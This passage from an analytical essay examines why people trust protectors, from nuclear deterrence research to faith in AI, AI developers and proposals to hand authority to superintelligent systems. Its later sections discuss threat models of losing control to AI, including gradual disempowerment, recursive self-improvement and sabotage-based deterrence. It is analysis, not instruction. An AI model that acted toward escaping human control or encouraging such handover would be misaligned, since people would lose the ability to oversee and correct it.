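In Lifton's defence, a few sentences about one's own death are a poor substitute for decades under the threat of nuclear war. Real attacks can change opinion far more. President Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51 per cent just before 11 September 2001 to 90 per cent two weeks later. *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, cites this as an example of how a threat can lead people to defend the system they live under. But Bush's opponents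 had also stopped criticising him, and he was visibly responding to the attacks. His rating fell over the following years. The rally shows that people turn to a leader in an emergency, but it's harder to say whether a constant danger that most people seldom think about has the same effect.

### Loss of control

Compensatory control theory offers an explanation of why threats lead people to trust protectors that doesn't involve death. It claims that people need to believe events are under control, so when they feel unable to control events themselves, they put more faith in something that can, such as God or the government. Nuclear war fits the theory well, since an ordinary citizen can do almost nothing to prevent or survive one.

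The best-known evidence comes from *God and the Government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008). In the first study, some participants described a recent pleasant event they had no control over, and others described one they had controlled completely. The no-control group then expressed a stronger belief in a God who controls events, but their belief in God as a creator did not change, which suggests that they wanted control and not just comfort. In other experiments, people who felt less in control defended their political system more. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on the belief in religion and government* (2008), also reports the reverse effect, that people overestimated their own control when the researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of outside systems.

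The pleasant events were a sensible precaution, because an unpleasant memory might have changed people's answers simply by upsetting them. The sample size was a more serious problem, with only nine people in each group of the first study. If the true effect is as large as later reviews estimated, a study of that size would detect it only about once in every six to eight attempts.

*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018), which Kay co-authored, repeated the experiment with forty-six times as many people per condition and a plan published in advance. It tested 438 Dutch and 391 American adults. On a seven-point scale, belief in a controlling God averaged 3.37 among Americans who recalled an uncontrolled event and 3.20 among those who recalled a controlled one. The Dutch averages were 2.55 and 2.76 respectively, a difference opposite to the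 one predicted. The American results were about eleven times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, and the Dutch results about five times as likely. *God and the government*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists only this attempt and classes it as a failure.

However, the experiment didn't lower participants' sense of control. The two groups said they felt about equally in charge of their lives, and their stories help explain why. One American's uncontrolled event was a dinner at which a neighbour quietly paid the bill, which is too harmless to make someone turn to God or a government for reassurance. The replication removes most of the support that the original study gave to the theory, but it can't show what happens to people who do lose control. It also tested only belief in God, not Kay's findings about government.

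Stronger methods of threatening people's sense of control may not exist yet. A 2015 review of fifty-five experiments put the average effect size of existing methods at about 0.5, later corrected to 0.38. But Hoogeveen and colleagues cite seven further experiments, by Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder, in which several such methods failed.

A weak correlation in the American sample fits the theory better. Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God (a rank correlation of −0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1). The Dutch sample showed no such correlation, and Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that Dutch people may look to the government or to science instead. But the Americans' belief could also have caused their feeling of less control, because someone who believes that God plans everything has a good reason to feel less in charge.

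If people do turn to outside sources of control, one protector might replace another. *God or Country* (Kay, Shepherd and colleagues, 2010) tested this in Eastern and Western cultures. According to Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country*, people defended their government more after reading that scientists thought God was unlikely to intervene in the world. This resembles Lifton's idea that nuclearism filled a gap left by older faiths, and the Sarov weapons designers who turned to the Orthodox Church would be an example of the reverse. But the experiments belong to the same line of work as the study that failed to replicate, so they can't offer much support for Lifton's idea until someone repeats them on a larger scale.

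### Ignorance, dependence and avoidance

People might also come to rely on a protector because they don't understand the danger. Few citizens know how a warhead works or what would happen in a nuclear crisis, and one might expect them either to learn more or to become suspicious. Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, predicted a different sequence in 2012:

1. People feel ignorant about an important issue.
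2. They feel dependent on the government to deal with it.
3. They trust the government more, because it's uncomfortable to doubt something one depends on.
4. They avoid information that might damage this trust, and so stay ignorant.

Shepherd and Kay tested the sequence in five studies with about 500 people in Canada and the United States. In the first, forty-eight Canadian students read about two obscure energy technologies, "plasma toroid fusion" and "electrodynamic fusion". Half got a simple explanation and half a technical one. As intended, those who read the technical version rated their understanding lower, by nearly two points on a nine-point scale (*d* = 1.18). Shepherd and Kay predicted that these students would also place more trust in the Canadian agencies responsible for energy, and they report that their studies supported this and the other steps in the sequence.

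Greater trust isn't necessarily a mistake. The students learned that the agencies included scientists, and it makes sense to rely on scientists more when a subject is too hard to follow. Avoiding information is more revealing. GOOD's *Ignorance Isn't Bliss* describes a study of the economy in which people who had read complicated material wanted to know less about the government's ability to manage the economy the more they felt affected by it. Shepherd and Kay found that people avoided information that was negative or might turn out to be. Angry Bear's *What's a person to do?* quotes them as saying that the avoidance seemed strongest for the issues people considered most urgent.

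Avoiding bad news about a protector would produce the one-sided confidence that Lifton saw in nuclearists, even without terror. Shepherd and Kay's sequence would also complete Falk's explanation by accounting for why many citizens trust their government, when the ignorance that secrecy causes could just as easily make them distrust it. The sequence fits the Americans who credited nuclear weapons with preventing conflict but doubted their own judgement.

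The evidence for this attractive theory is thin. The first study had twenty-four people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is very large for a short text. The studies date from the same period, and partly from the same laboratory, as *God and the Government*. They measured how much people wanted to avoid information, not how accurate their beliefs about risk were. A person might skip a depressing article about oil supplies and still have a fair idea of how much oil is left.

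### Liking a technology and judging its risks

The most reliable result on how a favourable view can change a risk judgement comes from research on technology, which finds that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they tend to think it is. Actual risk and benefit should be unrelated or rise together, because some useful technologies are dangerous and some are safe, while few useless technologies are very dangerous, since people have little reason to keep them.

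Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, attributed this to the affect heuristic, in which people use their general good or bad feeling about a technology as a shortcut to judge both its risk and its benefit. In one experiment, they gave people less time to answer, expecting them to rely more on feeling, and the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit became stronger. In the other, people rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading about either the risks or the benefits. Reading about one changed their ratings of the other, even though they had read nothing new about it.

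Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people, half American and half British. They used the original texts and published their plans beforehand. Each participant read only one kind of information and gave ratings on a ten-point scale.

| What people read | What they rated again | Average change |
|---|---|---|
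| The risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four changes went as Finucane and colleagues had predicted. The exception was that telling people a technology had little benefit did not make it seem riskier. In the replication, the correlation was −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the British, compared with −0.74 in the original study. Each correlation is based on only twelve points, one for every combination of a technology and a type of information. The correlations show that the pattern is consistent across groups, not that one person's view of the benefits almost determines her view of the risks. The changes in the table give a better idea of the size of the effect.

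For nuclearism, the most relevant change is the 0.62-point drop in perceived risk after people read about benefits. Learning that natural gas heats homes well gives a reader no obvious reason to think it is less likely to explode. By the same process, someone convinced that nuclear weapons have kept the peace might underestimate the chance of an accident or a false alarm, although success at deterring an enemy is weak evidence that a bomb won't fall off an aircraft. Nobody in either experiment rated warheads, and many people feel far more strongly about them than about food preservatives, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

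The role of feeling also remains uncertain in these experiments. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor Finucane showed that emotion produced the change. People may instead hear "beneficial" as "good" and "risky" as "bad" and try to give consistent answers. In the American half of the sample, the opposition between risk and benefit was somewhat stronger among people in a pleasant mood. This is weak evidence, since few participants felt bad, but it gives no sign that the bias depends on fear.

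Because of this replication, the link from a favourable view of a protector to a lower estimate of its risks is better supported than the link from threat to attachment. The replication supports Lifton's explanation only in part, because the bias should affect anyone who thinks well of nuclear weapons, whether that view comes from dread of extinction, patriotism or a careful reading of Waltz. A strategist could start with a reasoned belief in deterrence and still worry too little about accidents.

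### Expecting science to solve the problem

People who rely on a protector might also do less to protect themselves, even if they judge the danger correctly. In four experiments published in 2014, the Dutch psychologists Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens presented science either as advancing fast enough to soon control environmental and health problems or as making much less progress. People given the optimistic account were less inclined to act in environmentally friendly ways. Meijers and Rutjens thought this was because the account made the world seem more orderly, so people had less need to create order through their own behaviour.

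This resembles Lifton's complaint that supporters of missile defence were asking technology to do what people should do for themselves. But the studies measured what people did or intended to do, and doing less about a problem would be sensible if scientists really were about to solve it. The proposed explanation also depends on the need for order and control, which researchers have had trouble manipulating in other experiments.

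A German experiment with more than 650 people had the opposite result. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some of them about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let everyone spend real money on carbon offsets. Those who had heard about the proposal spent more, apparently because they found it threatening. Meijers and Rutjens described progress in general, while Merk's participants heard about a specific technology with obvious dangers. Nuclear weapons are more like the spraying than like scientific progress, so reminding people that they depend on the weapons might make some of them more active, as talk of nuclear war seems to have done before the marches of 1982.

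### Trust in place of knowledge

In 2000 the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich had about ninety American students rate twenty-five hazards on how much they knew about each one, how far they trusted the authorities responsible for it, and how large its risks and benefits were. More trust went with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit for unfamiliar hazards, but there was no significant relationship for hazards the students knew well. Siegrist and Cvetkovich concluded that people rely on trust when they lack knowledge.

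The study was small, and its participants were students who judged their own knowledge. It was also correlational, so it can't show that trust came first. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon later analysed British opinion on genetically modified food and found that trust in regulators seemed to follow from people's general attitude to the technology at least as much as it shaped that attitude. If so, trust and perceived risk both result from the same overall feeling, much as the affect heuristic suggests. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that trust matters less than is commonly thought, because correlations between trust and perceived risk are often around 0.3, which accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between people.

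Knowledge played a similar role in a recent experiment on a computerised financial adviser. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) asked 1,256 people about the adviser, and those who knew little about finance saw less risk in its advice when its humanlike manner led them to think it competent.

None of this research on trust shows that people were wrong. To see why, let *q* be the chance that a protector is reliable, *r*₁ the risk of harm if it is reliable and *r*₂ the risk if it isn't. A person's estimate of the risk should then be

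*R* = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂

Suppose a chemical plant has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious leak each year under a good inspector and a 2 per cent chance under a bad one. Residents who think the inspector is equally likely to be good or bad should put the risk at 1.05 per cent. If they then become 90 per cent sure that the inspector is good, they should lower their estimate to 0.29 per cent. Their trust has reduced the perceived risk by almost three-quarters. If the inspector has earned that trust, the lower estimate is more accurate, and residents who withheld their trust would overestimate the danger.

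Trust distorts judgement only when *q* is higher or lower than the evidence warrants, so finding a distortion requires some knowledge of how reliable the protector is. This knowledge is available for many protectors. Airlines, for example, have accident records covering millions of flights, and a nervous passenger who learns to trust a safe airline has corrected a mistake. The experiment on technologies avoids the problem by giving people information that has no bearing on the risk and showing that their estimates still change.

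Someone judging nuclear deterrence from its record has neither kind of check. The record is consistent with a wide range of yearly risks, so two people can trust the weapons to very different degrees without contradicting it. A citizen who relies on the government's assurance that deterrence is safe may be as sensible as the airline passenger, but she is much less likely to find out if she isn't.

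## Faith in AI and in AI developers as protectors

People have more recently begun to look to AI for protection, in three different ways. Some want AI systems to make important decisions because they expect the systems to decide better than people do. Governments want advanced AI as a weapon against other countries or a defense against them. Some people who fear AI hope that a careful company among those building the most capable models will keep it safe. A person can hold any of these hopes without the others. For example, a general might want AI-guided drones but never let a model choose when to go to war. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day might still distrust the company that made it.

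### AI as a guardian

A public dispute arose in November 2026 over the idea that people should let AI decide for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions and gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how common the view is.

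Mills describes the argument that refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove statistically safer than human drivers.

Trust in AI is easier to test in driving because cars cover so many miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A large fleet can drive that far, and a passenger's reliance on it is reasoned if she trusts it because of its record and can change her mind if the record gets worse. An AI that governed a country would have no such record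 when people first had to decide whether to trust it.

Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei told The New York Times that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. But he has said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

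Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thought more autonomy for AI in such work was often desirable and would save many lives.

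Axios stood by its report. Amodei had pointed to essays and interviews in which he defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction explains most of those remarks, since a medical or safety decision can be a task. The passage about distributing resources is harder to classify, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, even if a government calls it a task and gives it to a machine. But Amodei was describing one possible future in that passage, and he didn't say he wanted it.

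Other developers were already objecting to the idea of a handover, though without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without building anything different. All three companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before. Their statements are better evidence of what they want the public to believe about them than of what they would do with a superintelligent system.

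Expecting AI to rule is also different from trusting it to rule well. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wanted his audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will take over the running of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they have "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a published version of the lecture, presents this as his own opinion and not necessarily his employer's. Ball told Mills that some people in AI safety circles do think it would be good for AI to take over these roles.

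Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a worker at a large AI company who fits Ball's account. He told her that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other possibility once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. "AI God" is Teslo's own phrase for the ruler he expected. She thought he sounded resigned, and a person can expect AI to rule and hope that it will be merciful without having much faith in it.

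Some people who welcome AI rule don't expect it to protect people. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, who thinks of AI as humanity's heir, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it.

### AI as a weapon and a shield

Governments' hopes for AI are easier to document because officials state them openly. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan quoted President Trump as calling it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

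In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI will reshape relations between states "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could, for example, assign ten million of them to military strategy, ten million to designing weapons, and ten million to making drones. A country even three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares AI chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and uses AI for mutual defence.

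No war has tested this forecast. It rests mainly on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. These laws are well supported, but they describe what models can do in tests. An army also needs factories, fuel and soldiers, which even highly capable AI might not supply quickly.

Amodei also treats AI as a danger to the country that owns it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes his rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His worries include mass surveillance and swarms of fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies, but wants to ban governments from using them at home. He also suggests using AI to protect citizens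 from their own state, by giving anyone facing government action a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, applied nuclear deterrence to AI directly. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang had not yet moved to Meta. They think AI might produce "superweapons", such as a way to find every submarine or a missile defence that really worked, either of which could leave an enemy unable to retaliate. Their proposed safeguard is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, which works as follows:

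1. One country tries to get far ahead by building superintelligence.
2. Its rivals fear the project whether or not it succeeds. If the country controls the system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
3. The rivals threaten to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres.
4. The country expects the sabotage and doesn't try.

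Hendrycks and colleagues believe that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already roughly describes the position of the leading AI powers. Under MAIM, a country is safe because it can wreck its rivals' AI, so the plan requires trust in deterrence rather than in an AI system. Deterrence by sabotage, however, has no long record of keeping the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the approach promising but doubts that it could do more than slow AI development, and warns that it risks military escalation. If countries learned to protect their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

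Hendrycks and colleagues also explain how people might become dependent on AI without feeling any devotion to it. A company that lets AI make decisions works faster than one that doesn't, so its competitors have to follow. People then lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive. Armies face the same pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues write that people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". This is much closer to Falk's explanation of dependence on the bomb than to Lifton's, because it relies on competition rather than hidden fear.

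They also worry about how much danger governments would accept. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton decided during the Manhattan Project that the first atomic test should not go ahead if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than three in a million. They think that officials afraid of falling behind in AI might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control, at least 33,000 times Compton's limit. Such officials could judge the risk correctly and still accept it because they feared a rival more.

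### The developer as a safe pair of hands

Several leading AI developers say the technology they are building could be catastrophic. Anthropic calls its own position "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

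Whether the bet is good depends on how the careful company affects its competitors. As with the good and bad inspectors at the chemical plant, the overall risk is an average of the risk if the careful company stays ahead and the risk if a careless rival leads, weighted by the probability of each.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company leading the AI race would bring a 20 per cent risk and a careful one 10 per cent. If the careful company joins the race and leads half the time, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent. But if the added competition makes every company hurry, raising the two risks to 30 and 15 per cent, the overall risk becomes 22.5 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Outsiders can't easily measure any of these quantities, and the people best placed to estimate them work for the companies.

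In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give a more hopeful reason to keep building AI, which is that it should give people more power and leave them in control. They give the same reason for limiting how far superintelligence can surpass people. They added that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose humanity's control of its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), and they asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. In their view, even a perfectly aligned system, one that wanted what people want, might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding.

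In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) mocked Altman's concern, sarcastically wishing that someone could do something about it. The joke is a little unfair, since OpenAI's rivals would carry on if it stopped. But the developers' position does have a weakness, because each company can cite its competitors as the reason it has to continue.

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The wait was meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he said the wait could get longer. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly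 to improve its security and alignment.

Häggström (2026) harshly criticised Anthropic's new pledge in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the pledge, he thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumed that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once self-improvement took off, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days in all. Amodei had also called the pledge a "first small step" and an experiment, but the two men disagree about how close the danger is.

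The pledge is also hard for outsiders to check. A customer can see when Anthropic releases a model, but not when it finishes training one or what its researchers do with the model in the following two weeks. Until an outside body has access to records of this work, people who rely on the pledge are trusting the company.

In his policy essay, Amodei worries that AI soon "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that failed. He cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, as a precedent. He also thinks stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more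 than aeroplanes. A company can have commercial reasons for asking to be regulated, such as gaining a reputation for caution, but a developer that wants outsiders to be able to stop it is encouraging reasoned reliance more than faith.

### What the public trusts

Surveys in the United States mostly don't show widespread faith in AI developers. In a Pew Research Center study published in April 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. About as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. More than half of the AI experts Pew surveyed shared each doubt.

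Trust varies a great deal between countries. In a 25-country Pew survey from the same year, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. In India, about nine in ten people trusted their own government to do it. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, 72 per cent of people in China and 32 per cent in the United States trusted AI. Some of these differences may reflect how freely people criticise their government or how they use rating scales.

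People also use AI more than they trust it. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. People seem to depend on AI without being very attached to it, or perhaps they just find it convenient, since they will let a chatbot draft a letter that they intend to check.

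Opposition to the AI industry isn't always due to distrust of AI either. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites, 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and 77 per cent were worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Someone who admires AI might still oppose a data centre that could raise their electricity bill.

Support was higher for handing over political power. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing some of their members of parliament with an algorithm, though majorities in Britain and the United States opposed it. The question was hypothetical, and the answers may reflect distrust of politicians more than trust in algorithms. None of these surveys included a question about whether people would keep trusting AI after it had failed them, which would distinguish faith from ordinary confidence.

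### Giving up money because an AI has made a prediction

An experiment on trust in AI came closer to this by letting some people see an AI fail. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) paid people to face a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. Each person could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held one dollar. An AI system had supposedly predicted the choice already. Box B held three dollars if the AI had predicted that the person would take only that box, and was empty otherwise.

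| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Person takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Person takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

The contents were fixed before the person chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Someone who thinks the AI can predict her choice might still take only Box B, reasoning that people who do so tend to find the three dollars. The AI didn't actually predict anything; in the first study, for example, the researchers had programmed it to give the same answer for everyone.

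The four studies had 1,305 participants. In the first, 41 per cent took only Box B when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, which had 601 participants, 42 to 45 per cent did so with the AI and 15.3 per cent with a random generator. With these studies combined, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds exaggerate the change, since the proportion of people who took only Box B in the second study slightly less than tripled. The effect is still much larger than researchers have found in recent large replications of the experiments on thoughts of death.

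Some participants in the second study first chatted with a real language model, which had instructions to make them feel "Understood" and "Predicted". At the end of the chat, it told them it knew what they would do. The conversation had no measurable effect beyond that of simply calling the predictor an AI.

Naito and Shirado don't regard the choice as irrational in itself, because it can be right for someone who treats her own decision as evidence of what the AI predicted. But that reasoning works only if the AI is accurate enough. If *a* is its accuracy, whichever choice a person makes, taking only Box B has the higher expected payoff when

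3 × *a* > 1 + 3 × (1 − *a*)

which means that *a* must be more than two-thirds. Participants in the AI conditions thought on average that it would be right about 62 or 63 per cent of the time. At 62.5 per cent, taking only Box B would pay $1.88 on average and taking both would pay $2.13. Some individuals must have given higher estimates, but those who took one box did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both. So many of the people who gave up the dollar probably had too little confidence in the AI to justify it, even by this reasoning.

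In another of the studies, 303 people read about similar choices in everyday life, such as whether to decline a job interview because another employer had predicted whether they would keep looking. They chose the equivalent of taking one box in 26.7 per cent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert had, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction. Human experts had more influence than the AI, so the willingness to defer to a predictor is not specific to machines.

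The last study had five rounds, with feedback after each. For 101 people, the AI predicted in every round that they would take both boxes. The proportion who took only Box B fell over the rounds but was still 30.6 per cent in the last round, double the 15.3 per cent in the random condition of the second study. Naito and Shirado conclude that the effect persisted despite repeated failures.

This is the result most relevant to faith, but it has three problems. First, it compares two separate studies. Second, the AI was wrong only about people who took one box, so most participants in the last round saw it succeed, and even those who took one box every time had seen just four failures before their final choice. Third, nobody had told participants that the predictions would never change. Someone who hoped the AI would learn from her behaviour, which a random generator could not do, had a good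 reason to keep taking one box, since it could pay three dollars once the AI began to predict it.

People's feelings about AI had no detectable connection with their choices, although enthusiasts should have shown the effect most if affection for AI caused it. Beliefs about free will had no detectable connection either. People who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar, as were people who liked taking risks.

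The study also measured the AI's authority as a predictor, and included no question about whether the AI made participants feel safe. Accepting that authority is different from trusting the AI as a protector. A prisoner, for example, might believe that a surveillance system knows exactly what he will do next, and fear it for that reason.

### Horoscopes and algorithms

People may also believe in AI predictions for much the same reasons they believe in horoscopes. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people completed questionnaires and played a simulated investment game. Each person then received invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from a personality test. They rated on a seven-point scale how valid, reliable, useful and personal each prediction was.

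People who believed the astrological predictions more also tended to believe the AI more. After adjusting for age, education, attitudes and other differences, each extra point of belief in the astrological predictions was associated with about 0.31 more points of belief in the AI. Belief in the paranormal also predicted belief in the AI, but a more analytical style of thinking made no significant difference. Lee and colleagues call this pattern "rational superstition".

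That name may be too strong. The same people rated all three sources on the same scales, and some people give generous ratings to everything, which would produce a correlation even if they thought about AI and astrology quite differently. Participants did distinguish somewhat between the sources, rating astrology 0.66 points lower than AI for validity. People who received negative predictions also rated them 1.19 points lower for validity than people who received positive ones, whatever the source.

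A favourable attitude to AI mattered in this study, unlike in the experiment with boxes. Each additional point on a 4-to-40 scale of attitude to AI went with a 0.04-point increase in perceived validity, so the most and least favourable people would differ by about 1.4 points. The two results are compatible because this study asked for opinions while the experiment with boxes offered money, and someone who likes AI may praise its predictions without changing their behaviour.

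### AI as religion

Scholars were comparing AI to religion long before the current models. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineers had inherited a Christian hope of recovering the perfection that Adam lost. He found this hope in the development of nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci showed that popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil followed the pattern of Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, the present world is flawed, a transformation is coming soon, and the saved will live for ever, in new bodies in the religious writings and as software in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books.

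Kurzweil's hope of surviving death through technology fits Lifton's account of religion well, although it is a wish for literal immortality, like cryonics. But when Geraci spent time at the robotics institute where Moravec worked, he found that such ideas played little part in most researchers' daily work. A few famous authors can shape a field's public image even if their colleagues don't share their beliefs.

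More recent books use the religious comparison to criticize or warn. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley's plans for superintelligence and space colonies form an ideology of technological salvation. He thinks much of the science behind them is wrong, so his argument doesn't depend on the religious comparison. In *The God Test* (2026), the journalist Robert Wright presents AI as a test that humanity can pass only by learning to cooperate. He uses "God" to describe the size of the challenge, not to report that anyone worships AI.

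AI developers also accuse others of religious thinking. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He was referring to some of those who predicted disaster in 2023 and 2024, whose language reminded him of religion or science fiction. But in the same essay he calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that will hand humanity "almost unimaginable power". A critic could just as easily call that language religious, which suggests that vocabulary is weak evidence of religious thinking.

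The most quotable evidence about Anthropic has the same limitation. Mills mentions a slide, several years old, that became public during a lawsuit and described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Unlike Teslo's "AI God", this phrase came from inside the company, but the slide can't show whether its author was sincere, exaggerating or joking, or how many colleagues agreed. It also doesn't show that confidence in AI would survive evidence against it or that believers treat doubt as disloyal, both of which are necessary for religious faith in the narrower sense used for the bomb.

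Faith in AI has become literal worship in at least one case. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future. Its purpose, according to official documents that became public in 2017, was the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. He closed it a few years later and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it. The church is good evidence that someone can hold such a belief, but it has remained tiny even as more than a billion people have started using AI.

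The Catholic Church has taken seriously the possibility that people might worship AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, called it idolatry to put a human creation in God's place. It warned that AI might be "even more seductive than traditional idols" because AI can speak, or seem to. Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis that May, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October 2026 he told AI scientists that people must keep oversight of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He also said that treating AI systems as legal persons could obscure human responsibility.

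Like Chapman's charge of heresy against the bomb, this is a judgement about where people ought to place their trust, and it doesn't show that many Catholics or engineers have misplaced it. The Pope's concern about responsibility applies even if nobody worships AI, because an official who considers a model a mere tool can still blame it for a decision he was responsible for.

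## Whether faith in an AI protector would bend risk judgment

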